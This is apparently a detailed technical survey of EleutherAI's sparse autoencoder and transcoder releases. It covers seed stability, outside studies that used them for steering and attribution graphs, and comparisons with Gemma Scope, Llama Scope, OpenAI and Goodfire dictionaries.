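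To build a more stable dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs trained with different seeds, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents.

### Whether a true list of features could exist

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model really uses. Some researchers had hoped for such a list because it might let them check, for example, that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose instead recommend looking for useful categories that can be divided further. Their results support this view of individual dictionaries but don't rule out the existence of a true list.

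Song and colleagues built a counterexample by training SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known directions. The SAEs recovered the known directions well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to each other was only 0.77. The spare latents gave each SAE several acceptable ways to represent the same direction. Song and colleagues therefore think researchers should try to improve agreement between SAEs before giving up on it.

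Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from a fixed list and show mathematically that larger dictionaries should then recover more of the list, starting with the most common directions. In two models that turn whole texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents also appeared in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

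This fits the finding that common features match best across seeds. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. A model could have a core of features that nearly every dictionary recovers and many rarer ones whose recovery depends on the seed. But Peng and colleagues didn't test ordinary language models, and a stable core doesn't mean that the remaining features belong to a single correct list.

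### Gemma Scope and shared starting weights

Using the same seed throughout a release can make its dictionaries look misleadingly similar. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the successful matches probably depended on the shared seed.

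Two latents that start in the same direction can match simply because they change little during training. If each ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.84 to that starting direction, and their changes are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other will be about 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71, just above the cut-off. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many latents this close to their starting directions in TopK transcoders, but most of the active latents in their JumpReLU transcoder had moved much further. The effect may therefore be smaller in Gemma Scope, which also uses JumpReLU.

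EleutherAI's comparison of neighbouring Gemma layers has the same weakness. That comparison led to its advice to train wide dictionaries on a few layers. A shared seed wouldn't by itself explain why the residual stream layers matched better than the MLPs, but it may have inflated the match rates for both. Anyone who matches latents across layers in EleutherAI's dictionaries should first check whether the dictionaries started from the same weights.

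### What a single-seed release can support

Most of EleutherAI's releases provide one dictionary for each hookpoint and size. One dictionary is enough for claims about individual latents, such as which text activates a latent or how removing it changes the model's output. If removing the latent for Supreme Court citations made the model worse at writing them, that result would hold even if no other seed produced the latent.

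A single dictionary is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a feature. If none of its latents responds to deception, another seed might still produce one that does. A single dictionary also can't show how many features a model has, or that the model divides a concept the same way the dictionary does. If one SAE has separate latents for court citations and licence terms, the model may not treat them as separate categories.

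Users can check some latents without training new SAEs. For Pythia 160M, they can look for a latent in the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained with other seeds and published in *sae_overlap*. For Llama 3.1 8B, they can compare the MLP dictionaries in the 32x and 64x sets. A close match would suggest that a latent is robust, provided the two sets started from different weights. A missing match would be weaker evidence, because the seed isn't the only difference between the two sets.

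In the v2 set for Llama 3 8B, the layer 24 SAE is probably the safest choice, because shorter training lowers agreement between seeds. To test whether a latent from any SAE in that set depends on the seed, a user would have to train a second SAE with a new seed.

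## Studies that used the dictionaries, the library or the pipeline

Outside researchers can load EleutherAI's trained dictionaries, train their own with the sparsify library, or use only the delphi pipeline and its scores. A fault in one Pythia dictionary would affect every study that loaded it, but not studies that used sparsify to train new ones.

At least three outside studies loaded the weights. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared the features of two Pythia models. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used EleutherAI's first set for Llama 3 8B to make that model follow the text in its prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested how well maps of the links between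 latents predict the results of experiments.

Two other studies trained their own SAEs with sparsify. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) looked for latents that start step-by-step reasoning. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) trained each SAE to cover several layers.

| Study | What it used | Language models | Subject |
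|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Trained SAEs | Pythia 70M and 160M | Similarity of features between models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trained SAEs | Llama 3 8B | Steering a model to follow its prompt |
| Li | Trained SAEs | Pythia 70M, 70M deduplicated and 160M | Accuracy of attribution graphs |
| He and colleagues | sparsify | Qwen3 0.6B and 4B | Triggering step-by-step reasoning |
| Ghilardi and colleagues | sparsify and the explanation pipeline | Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B | Cheaper training |
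| Heap and colleagues | Code adapted from sparsify and delphi | Pythia 70M to 6.9B | SAEs on random networks |
| Chen | delphi's fuzzing tests only | GPT-2 | Clues that give away the answers |

The table excludes studies that used Pythia SAEs from other sources. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used Marks and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia 70M, which have 32,768 latents at each layer, the same number as EleutherAI's. Van der Ben and colleagues scored Pythia 160M SAEs from SAEBench.

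### Comparing features between Pythia models

Lan and colleagues asked whether different language models arrange their features in similar ways. Cosine similarity, which Paulo and Belrose used to compare seeds, doesn't work here, because vectors in Pythia 70M have 512 entries and those in Pythia 160M have 768. The team used a longer method:

1. Run the same 100 passages of web text through both models and their SAEs.
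2. Pair each latent with the latent in the other model whose activity correlates with it most.
3. Drop pairs that mainly respond to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents share a partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remain.
4. Compare the two sets of decoder directions with SVCCA, a measure that looks for combinations of coordinates in one space that correlate with combinations in the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.
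5. Shuffle the pairs at random and repeat, to see what score chance would give.

These are the scores for groups of related latents in layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M:

| Group | Latents | Score | Score with shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
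| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Across the remaining latents, the middle layers of the two models matched best. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, gave much lower scores, though many were still above chance. The two models therefore seem to share the broad arrangement of their features more than the exact distances between them.

The result covers only the one-fifth of latents that passed the filters, and the filters favour latents that respond to the same words. The first layer showed no significant similarity, though it should have matched well if some of the similarity elsewhere came from how both models arrange their vocabulary.

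The text was also short, at 30,000 tokens. With the usual values of k for these releases, the average latent would be active on about 15 of those tokens in Pythia 70M and 29 in Pythia 160M, so many of the pairings rest on very few examples.

Lan and colleagues and Li both treat these SAEs as residual stream dictionaries, although EleutherAI's model card for Pythia 160M describes them as MLP SAEs. When Li ran the Pythia 160M SAEs for layers 6 and 7 on the residual stream, they left only 7.1% and 6.3% of the variance unexplained, which would be very unlikely if they had learned to reconstruct something else. The SAEs that Li loaded for Pythia 70M left between 10% and 17% unexplained, so that release probably contains residual stream SAEs as well as MLP ones.

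### Steering Llama 3 8B

A model's prompt may contradict what the model learned in training. If a passage names a company's new director, for example, the model may still answer with the old one. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models follow the passage by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and α is the strength. Earlier methods chose many latents whose activity correlated with following the passage. Zhang and colleagues found that some single latents worked better than the whole collection.

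To find the important candidates, they steered each one separately and recorded the five latents whose activity rose most in each affected layer. They then favoured latents that many other candidates activated, and steered only those in the most effective layer and earlier layers. This left eight latents for Gemma 2 9B.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on two sets of questions. SPARE is the strongest of the earlier methods. "Correct answers kept" is the accuracy on conflict-free questions that the model already answered correctly.

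| | NQ-Swap | Macnoise | Correct answers kept, NQ-Swap | Correct answers kept, Macnoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.3% | 2.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| SPARE | 68.8% | 55.7% | 88.2% | 82.8% |
| Fewer, selected latents | 72.8% | 63.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |

Accuracy without steering is close to zero because Zhang and colleagues selected questions on which the model had ignored the passage. They report an average relative improvement of 18% over the best earlier method across three models, but much of it comes from Gemma on Macnoise. The relative gain for Llama 3 8B alone is about 10%. The four-point gain on NQ-Swap is about the size of the standard deviation between runs, and the smaller loss of correct answers is the clearer benefit.

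The method needs SAEs for consecutive layers, which EleutherAI's first Llama 3 8B set seems to provide but the v2 set does not. For Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues used Llama Scope, a set from another group. EleutherAI's dictionaries for that model cover only layers 23 and 29, so they would not have worked.

SPARE itself may also depend on EleutherAI's weights. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama 3 8B using "public pre-trained SAEs" whose supplier the main text doesn't name. They edited four consecutive layers, which the v2 set couldn't support, so EleutherAI's first set is a likely source. The study isn't in the table because its use of EleutherAI's weights is unconfirmed.

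Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy fell to nearly zero when they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's edited output, because the SAE's reconstruction had lost too much information. They instead added only the change produced by the edit to the model's activations. He and colleagues did the same, and Zhang and colleagues added the latent's direction itself. Successful steering therefore shows that a latent's direction has a useful effect, but not that the dictionary reconstructs activations well.

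### Triggering step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3

Language models often solve problems better when prompted to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In January 2026, He and colleagues asked whether activating a few latents could have the same effect without the instruction. They tested six models, but used SAEs trained with sparsify only for the two Qwen3 models, from Alibaba.

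They gave each model 1,000 school maths problems twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking for reasoning. They listed the latents whose activity at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts, then steered each one separately to see which improved the answers. They chose five latents in layer 19 for Qwen3 0.6B and five in layer 29 for Qwen3 4B.

The final test steered these latents only at the first generated token. If a is a latent's value before TopK, the steered value is

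a′ = a + α × average of |a|

with α set to 25 for the smaller model and 70 for the larger. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, BBH here is a logical deduction task, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, BBH | 39.6% | 66.4% | 82.8% |
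| Qwen3 0.6B, GPQA | 26.7% | 24.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, BBH | 83.2% | 88.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 32.8% | 27.7% | 18.8% |

On GSM8K, steering did about as well as the step-by-step prompt, even though the steered models were told not to reason. Qwen3 4B used an average of 141 tokens with steering, compared with 421 with the step-by-step prompt. By contrast, adding the average difference between the two prompts' activations, without an SAE, left Qwen3 4B at 34.6%.

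The step-by-step scores may be too low, though. On GPQA, both Qwen3 models' reasoned answers averaged about 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that nearly all of them hit a 512-token limit. He and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't help much on GPQA, but many answers may have been cut off. In a separate test of a DeepSeek model, where answers averaged over 3,500 tokens, reasoning raised the GPQA score from 34.3% to 42.9%. Some GSM8K answers probably hit the limit too, so steering may have matched only reasoning that was cut short.

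He and colleagues also tried the reverse, suppressing 25 reasoning-related latents in Qwen3 4B while using the step-by-step prompt. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on BBH, although average answer length stayed about the same. They compared this with ordinary prompting but not with suppressing 25 random latents, so some of the drop could come from general damage to the model.

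### How much the result depends on sparsify's defaults

He and colleagues say they trained the Qwen3 SAEs with sparsify's default configuration and k = 192. But EleutherAI's example command for Llama 3 8B sets k to 192 explicitly, which would be unnecessary if 192 were the default, so the value may come from that example.

The choice of k affects which latents the method can find. A latent that misses the top k counts as zero, so a smaller k would hide weaker differences between the two prompts. Steering also goes through TopK, so each inactive latent that it pushes into the top 192 displaces another. Since Paulo and Belrose found that a larger k makes latents depend more on the seed, a second SAE trained with a different seed might not contain the same five latents.

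The training text could also matter, because it was EleutherAI's sample of SmolLM2's training data, not the text used to train Qwen3.

The main finding doesn't depend on these settings. With an SAE from the company Goodfire, steering one latent raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score from 24.5% to 73.3%, and Google's SAEs gave similar results for Gemma 3. It is still unclear whether Qwen3 needs five latents because of the language model itself or because of how these SAEs were set up.

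The paper also gives the wrong size for the Qwen3 4B SAE. It lists 26,624 latents, but three of the five steered latents have indices above that, up to 66,391. An expansion factor of 32 would give 2,560 × 32 = 81,920 latents, enough to include all five. The SAE file would show the actual size.

### One SAE for several layers

Covering a whole model takes a lot of compute, so EleutherAI recommended training wide dictionaries on a few layers. Ghilardi and colleagues instead used sparsify to train one SAE on several similar layers. They measured the angle between activations in different layers, grouped the layers with the smallest angles, and drew each training vector from a random layer in the group. They trained every SAE on a billion tokens of the Pile, with an expansion factor of 16 and k = 128.

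For Pythia 160M, six SAEs covered every layer except the last, which was left out because its errors followed a different pattern. This reduced total computation by 42.5%, compared with about 53% for Pythia 410M and 1B. The average share of unexplained variance was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with separate SAEs.

A fairer comparison is with smaller SAEs on every layer that take the same total computation:

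| Pythia 160M | Variance unexplained | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Similar layers grouped | 10.8% | 6.01% |
| Evenly spaced groups | 11.4% | 5.40% |
| Smaller SAE for each layer | 11.5% | 7.37% |

Sharing an SAE clearly helped the model's predictions. Choosing the groups by similarity is harder to justify from this table, because evenly spaced groups had a lower loss increase. On the two larger models, grouping by similarity did only slightly better on both measures.

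Ghilardi and colleagues used EleutherAI's pipeline to explain 64 latents from each SAE, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer. SAEs shared by a group of layers had detection and fuzzing scores close to those of separate SAEs for each layer, as long as the layers in the group were similar. These scores aren't comparable with EleutherAI's own, because EleutherAI used other models to explain and score latents.

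### Neuronpedia's pages

Neuronpedia hosts the 64x dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate source for each hookpoint, such as "23-eleuther_gp-mlp-262k" for the MLP of layer 23. Visitors can open a latent by number or jump to a random one. They can also ask the site's team to enable running new text through the dictionaries.

Hosting activation data online can save researchers work. Zhang and colleagues based their steering strengths on each latent's highest activation. They got these values from Neuronpedia for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but for Llama 3 8B they had to run a dataset through EleutherAI's SAEs and measure the activations themselves.

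### Attribute and attribution graphs

EleutherAI also has a library called Attribute for making attribution graphs, which map how latents influence each other and the model's output on one prompt. Attribute replaces the MLPs with transcoders and makes a node for each active latent. It draws an arrow from one latent to another if the first affects the second, and weights the arrow by the size of the effect. Other nodes represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

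Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write in the joint report led by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath that EleutherAI released Attribute independently of circuit-tracer, a similar library from participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme. Attribute supports cross-layer transcoders, while circuit-tracer supports both cross-layer and per-layer ones. EleutherAI's published skip transcoders are per-layer, so circuit-tracer may suit them better, although users might have to convert the files first.

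By mid-2025, people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. This shows interest in the method, but not how many people use Attribute.

In the same report, Shabalin, Piotrowski and their co-authors recommend keeping graphs readable by training transcoders with five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then removing the least important ones. A set with k = 32 at each of 12 layers has 384 active latents per token, so by this rule it would suit a graph with roughly 40 to 80 latents.

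Matching the original model's predictions more closely doesn't guarantee a better circuit graph. The same group fine-tuned skip transcoders for GPT-2 so that the model's predictions with all the transcoders in place would match the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, the share of influence that can be traced through latents, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Sparsify's end-to-end option has a similar aim, so this score is also worth checking when using it for circuit tracing.

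Each graph also describes only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not its general method for addition. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead show something like a lookup table, so the transcoders may break up a structure that the model uses.

### How TopK affects the graphs

Li used EleutherAI's Pythia SAEs to study a problem that the TopK cut-off causes for attribution graphs. Researchers use these graphs to predict how altering one latent will change later ones, but the predictions rely on the same latents staying active.

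The eight-latent example from earlier shows what goes wrong. With x = (2.7, 2.3, 0.7, 0.3) and k = 2, latents 1 and 2 are active. Suppose that removing a latent in the previous layer lowers the second entry of x from 2.3 to 0.9:

| Latent | Before | Predicted by the usual graph | Real value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Latent 6 now has a higher encoded value than latent 2 and replaces it, but the graph does not account for the switch. Li measures the error as the length of the difference between the predicted and real changes, divided by the length of the real change. The error here is about 0.75, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

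Such switches are common in the real dictionaries. In the five pairs of neighbouring SAEs that Li tested, removing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, while reducing its activation by a tenth did so in only 19–25%. When a removal changed the set of active latents, those that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every latent's encoded value, then reapplies TopK. This reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia 70M.

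However, the margin graph was worse at predicting the model's output on subject-verb agreement, which Li tested with the same pair of SAEs. Latents that switched on or off made the reconstructed activation change more than the real activation did. Rerunning the model was also faster than using the margin graph for the numbers of experiments that Li timed. The method is therefore more useful for understanding errors in the graphs than as a practical replacement. Li tested only SAEs, but TopK transcoders have the same cut-off and probably the same problem.

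Li also trained SAEs with six seeds and found another reason why dictionaries disagree. When Li transferred a graph from one seed to another, much of the loss involved latents just below the second SAE's activation cut-off. Some latents that seem to be missing with a new seed may therefore be present but slightly too weak to activate.

Li trained these SAEs because "no public release offers a second training seed". EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* does include several seeds, but it doesn't cover any two neighbouring layers, so it wouldn't have been suitable.

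### Who trained the "mntss" transcoders

EleutherAI's account hosts a set of Llama 3.2 1B skip transcoders labelled "mntss", one for each of the model's 16 MLPs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues probably trained them, judging by their circuit-tracer documentation. This can't be confirmed from EleutherAI's page, which has no model card and lists only one contributor, a user called "nev" who uploaded the files but may not have trained them.

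Folder names such as "layers.0.mlp" follow sparsify's style, so someone may have converted the files for use with EleutherAI's tools. Until the files' origin is clearer, studies that use this set shouldn't count as users of EleutherAI's own transcoders.

### Which parts researchers use most

The explanation pipeline is probably the most widely used part of EleutherAI's work, though this is a guess. In the table, the trained SAEs, sparsify and the pipeline each have three users. Neuronpedia's users also rely on the pipeline indirectly, because Neuronpedia scores explanations with a modified version of it. Among the trained dictionaries, the small Pythia SAEs seem to be the most used, with two studies compared with one for Llama 3 8B.

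Better numbers are hard to get because several of EleutherAI's model pages don't track downloads, and downloads wouldn't distinguish a published study from a quick test. Papers can also be vague about what they used. Lan et al. cite EleutherAI's code repository instead of a particular set of weights, and date it to 2023, a year before it existed. Ghilardi et al. and He et al. name sparsify without a version, so it's hard to check what "default" meant at the time.

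None of the studies in the table used EleutherAI's own skip transcoders or its Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries.

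## How the design differs from other open releases

EleutherAI publishes fewer dictionaries per language model than the groups behind the largest open suites. Its two sets for Llama 3.1 8B cover only layers 23 and 29, while Llama Scope, a suite from Fudan University, covers all 32. EleutherAI's main advantages are public training text and a short training program that works on many other language models. No published test appears to compare its Llama or Pythia dictionaries with another group's on the same model, so it's unclear whose are better.

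### Five releases for comparison

*Llama Scope* (2024) is the closest comparison, because it covers the same 8-billion-parameter model. It has 256 dictionaries, with two widths at each of four positions in each of the 32 layers.

Google DeepMind has released two suites for its own Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, or over 2,000 including versions that differ only in sparsity. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extends the work to five sizes of Gemma 3 and adds more kinds of dictionary.

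Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released their code and SAEs for GPT-2 small, but only a viewer for their largest GPT-4 SAE. The company Goodfire released an SAE for a single layer in each of two Llama models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, 2025).

| | EleutherAI (Llama 8B and Pythia) | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | OpenAI | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
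| Language models | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 70M–410M | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3, 270M–27B | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Hookpoints | Residual stream, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders, multi-layer | Residual stream in the paper | Probably residual stream |
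| Layers | 23 and 29 for Llama 3.1; other sets vary | Every layer | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | Every layer | Layer 8 in the paper | 19 in the 8B, 50 in the 70B |
| Activation function | TopK | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | Probably ReLU |
| Latents | Mostly 32,768–262,144 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 16,384 to about 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million | 2,048–131,072 in the paper | – |
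| Active latents per token | Fixed, or adjustable in the 64x set | One setting per width | Several settings | Targets from 10 to 150 | Several settings in the paper | 91 and 121 on average |
| Training text | RedPajama v2, the Pile | SlimPajama | Similar to Gemma 1's, not public | Similar to Gemma 3's, not public; also chats | – | Chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M for the 8B |
| Training tokens | About 8 billion in finished sets | – | 4–16 billion | – | – | – |
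| Published evaluation | Explanation scores for Llama 3.1 8B | In the paper | Standard metrics for each SAE | In the paper | In the paper | Sparsity; steering test without scores |
| Explanations or viewer | Explanations for Llama 3.1 8B | Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia | Own viewer | Labels through Goodfire's software |
| Licence | MIT, or none given | – | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 | MIT | Meta's Llama licences |
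| Training code | sparsify | – | – | – | Yes | – |

A dash means the detail is unconfirmed. OpenAI's code repository includes the training code and has an MIT licence. Anyone who uses Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B must accept Meta's licence for both the SAE and the language model.

### Following a feature through the model

With a dictionary at every layer, a user can look for the layer where a feature first appears. For example, to find where Llama 3.1 8B first represents that a sentence is a question, a user can check the residual stream layer by layer with Llama Scope, then check whether attention or the MLP added the feature. They could find the feature at layer 23 with EleutherAI's sets, but not trace where it came from. EleutherAI has no attention dictionaries for the Llama 8B models, although sparsify can train them.

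Llama Scope uses the same two widths at every layer, so a difference between two layers is less likely to come from how the dictionaries were trained. By contrast, EleutherAI's Llama sets mix finished SAEs with early checkpoints, and its Pythia sets differ in k.

Llama Scope's drawback is its size. Its 256 dictionaries have about 21 million latents and 172 billion weights in total, over 20 times as many weights as the language model. Most users will only need a few dictionaries at a time.

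Gemma Scope 2 also has dictionaries that span several layers. A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several layers together, so a single latent can represent a feature spread across them. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of every model, and cross-layer transcoders on the two smallest.

A single layer can be enough for steering. He et al. used one latent from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B to trigger step-by-step reasoning. But in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Goodfire reports that some latents had little or no effect, even though they looked much like others that worked well. It suspects that some features are spread over several layers, so changing one layer affects only part of them. Checking this would require dictionaries at other layers, which Goodfire's release doesn't have.

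### Testing the skip path

Gemma Scope 2 is also useful for testing EleutherAI's design, because McDougall and colleagues trained each transcoder both with and without a skip path. EleutherAI's releases for Llama 3.2 1B and the DeepSeek model pair skip transcoders with SAEs instead, so a user can't isolate the effect of the skip path with them.

McDougall and colleagues found that the skip path lowered the share of unexplained variance at a given sparsity, which agrees with EleutherAI's results. In their attribution graphs for a prompt on Gemma 3 1B, the skip path also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output.

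This seems to conflict with Lindsey and colleagues' finding that skip transcoders had lower replacement scores at the same reconstruction error, but the measures are different. A graph can concentrate its influence in a few latents even when much of the influence comes from reconstruction errors. The Gemma graphs also cover only one prompt, so they are weak evidence that skip paths help with tracing circuits.

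### Widths and sparsity levels

Gemma Scope includes two series of SAEs, one for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and one for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs in each series share a hookpoint, and their widths double from 16,384 up to 524,288 latents. With these, users can study feature splitting, in which a latent for a broad concept in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. EleutherAI's later Pythia 160M releases also vary the width, but on a much smaller language model.

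Most Gemma Scope SAEs come in several versions with different sparsity, so users can check whether a result depends on how many latents are active. Each version is a separate dictionary, so users first have to match latents across versions. EleutherAI's 64x MultiTopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B don't require this matching, because each one works at several values of k, the number of active latents, and every latent keeps the same direction at each value.

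Gemma Scope 2 also includes versions of some dictionaries trained with extra seeds, at one combination of width and sparsity for each type. Researchers can use these to check how much a dictionary depends on its seed in models of up to 27 billion parameters, while EleutherAI's published seeds are for a small model. The original Gemma Scope used the same seed throughout.

### TopK and JumpReLU

With TopK, the number of active latents is the same for every token. JumpReLU lets it vary by giving each latent its own threshold θ:

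JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the latent's encoded value. In Gemma Scope, training adjusts the thresholds along with the other weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Researchers control sparsity by changing λ, so they can't set the average number of active latents directly as they can with k. Gemma Scope 2 uses a different penalty that pulls the average towards a chosen target. Training is also more complicated than with TopK, because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change which latents are active. This gives a gradient of zero, so Lieberum and colleagues had to approximate it near the threshold.

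The eight-latent example from earlier shows the difference after training. Suppose latents 1 to 4 have a threshold of 1 and latents 5 to 8 have a threshold of 2.

| Activation vector | Active with TopK, k = 2 | Squared error | Active with JumpReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1, and 5 or 6 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (2.7, 2.3, 0.7, 0.3) | 1, 2 | 0.16 | 1, 2 | 0.16 |
| (3.25, 1.75, 1.25, −0.25) | 1, 2 | 2.25 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

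Both rules keep two latents on average. The vector in the first row needs only one latent, but TopK adds another that makes the output worse. The vector in the last row needs three, and TopK drops one. The example favours JumpReLU because its thresholds were chosen to suit these vectors. A trained TopK dictionary would adapt its directions to the fixed k.

JumpReLU also makes it easier to monitor a single latent. Whether the latent is active depends only on its own encoded value, so a program for Llama 3.1 8B needs just one row of the encoder, or 4,096 multiplications per token. With TopK, the program also has to compare the latent with all the others, and encoding all 131,072 latents takes about 537 million multiplications per token.

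For the same reason, a JumpReLU latent can't switch off just because another latent becomes stronger, as latents did in Li's experiments with EleutherAI's Pythia SAEs. It can still switch off if its own value falls below the threshold.

TopK's advantage is that it makes the amount of computation predictable. McDougall and colleagues used this for their multi-layer dictionaries, which they typically trained with BatchTopK and then converted to JumpReLU, with thresholds that keep nearly the same latents active. Llama Scope also converts its TopK SAEs to use thresholds. Users of EleutherAI's MultiTopK dictionaries could probably do the same, since Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold works after this kind of training.

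The choice of SAE architecture affects interpretability less than reconstruction accuracy. Lieberum and colleagues compared TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and found little difference in interpretability as measured by human ratings and simulation scores. Reconstruction seems slightly better when the number of active latents can vary. According to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK consistently reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and about as well as JumpReLU.

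Goodfire avoided both TopK and JumpReLU in its earlier SAE for Llama 3 8B because it was concerned that they produce some latents that are active very often. It used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead, and its newer SAEs build on that work. Lieberum and colleagues found a group of these very frequently active latents in Gemma Scope. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on such latents, which TopK lacks, and a strong version of the penalty removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

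The L1 penalty doesn't discourage duplicate latents, because two copies at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Goodfire often found such duplicates, and suppressing a behaviour frequently meant changing more than one of them. With TopK, each active copy takes up one of the k places, which should discourage duplicates.

### Web text and chats

Anyone can download RedPajama v2, which EleutherAI used for its main Llama dictionaries, and train another dictionary on the same text. This isn't possible with the Gemma suites because Google hasn't released their training text, but Google could use text much closer to what its language models learned from. Only the Pythia dictionaries were trained on text that is both publicly available and close to what the language models learned from.

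Goodfire trained its SAEs on chats because it wanted to steer a chat assistant. In its experiments, SAEs trained on web text or on a model without chat training had interesting latents but transferred less well to chat. Goodfire based this conclusion partly on its impressions of the latents and published no figures for the comparison. It suspects that many important features, such as those for the style of a reply, are active on the special tokens that structure a conversation. These tokens don't appear in ordinary web text, so EleutherAI's Llama dictionaries probably lack such latents.

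Lieberum and colleagues' results are more encouraging for dictionaries trained on ordinary text. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with the output of SAEs trained on either the chat version or the base model. Both sets of SAEs increased the loss by small, nearly equal amounts. The base model's SAEs left more variance unexplained, perhaps because they missed some chat features that have little effect on the next token.

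The two results are compatible, because a dictionary can reconstruct most activations well and still lack a good latent for steering. EleutherAI's dictionaries may therefore work fairly well on the text of Llama's chat responses, but using them to change how the assistant behaves is riskier.

Goodfire tried mixing chats with web text and got more varied latents, but also far more that were dead or very rarely active. It suspects that each feature received too little training, in which case a longer run might help.

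### Evaluation and labels

Lieberum and colleagues published standard measurements for every Gemma Scope SAE, so users can look up how each one performs before choosing. For most of EleutherAI's Llama and Pythia dictionaries, users have to measure reconstruction error and loss themselves, and EleutherAI's sparsify has no built-in test for loss.

Loss increases are comparable only between dictionaries at the same kind of hookpoint. In Gemma Scope, residual stream SAEs raised the loss more than MLP and attention SAEs, although they left similar shares of the variance unexplained. The residual stream carries everything that later layers receive from earlier ones, while an MLP adds only a small part of it. An MLP dictionary that raises the loss by 1% is therefore not necessarily better than a residual stream dictionary that raises it by 3%.

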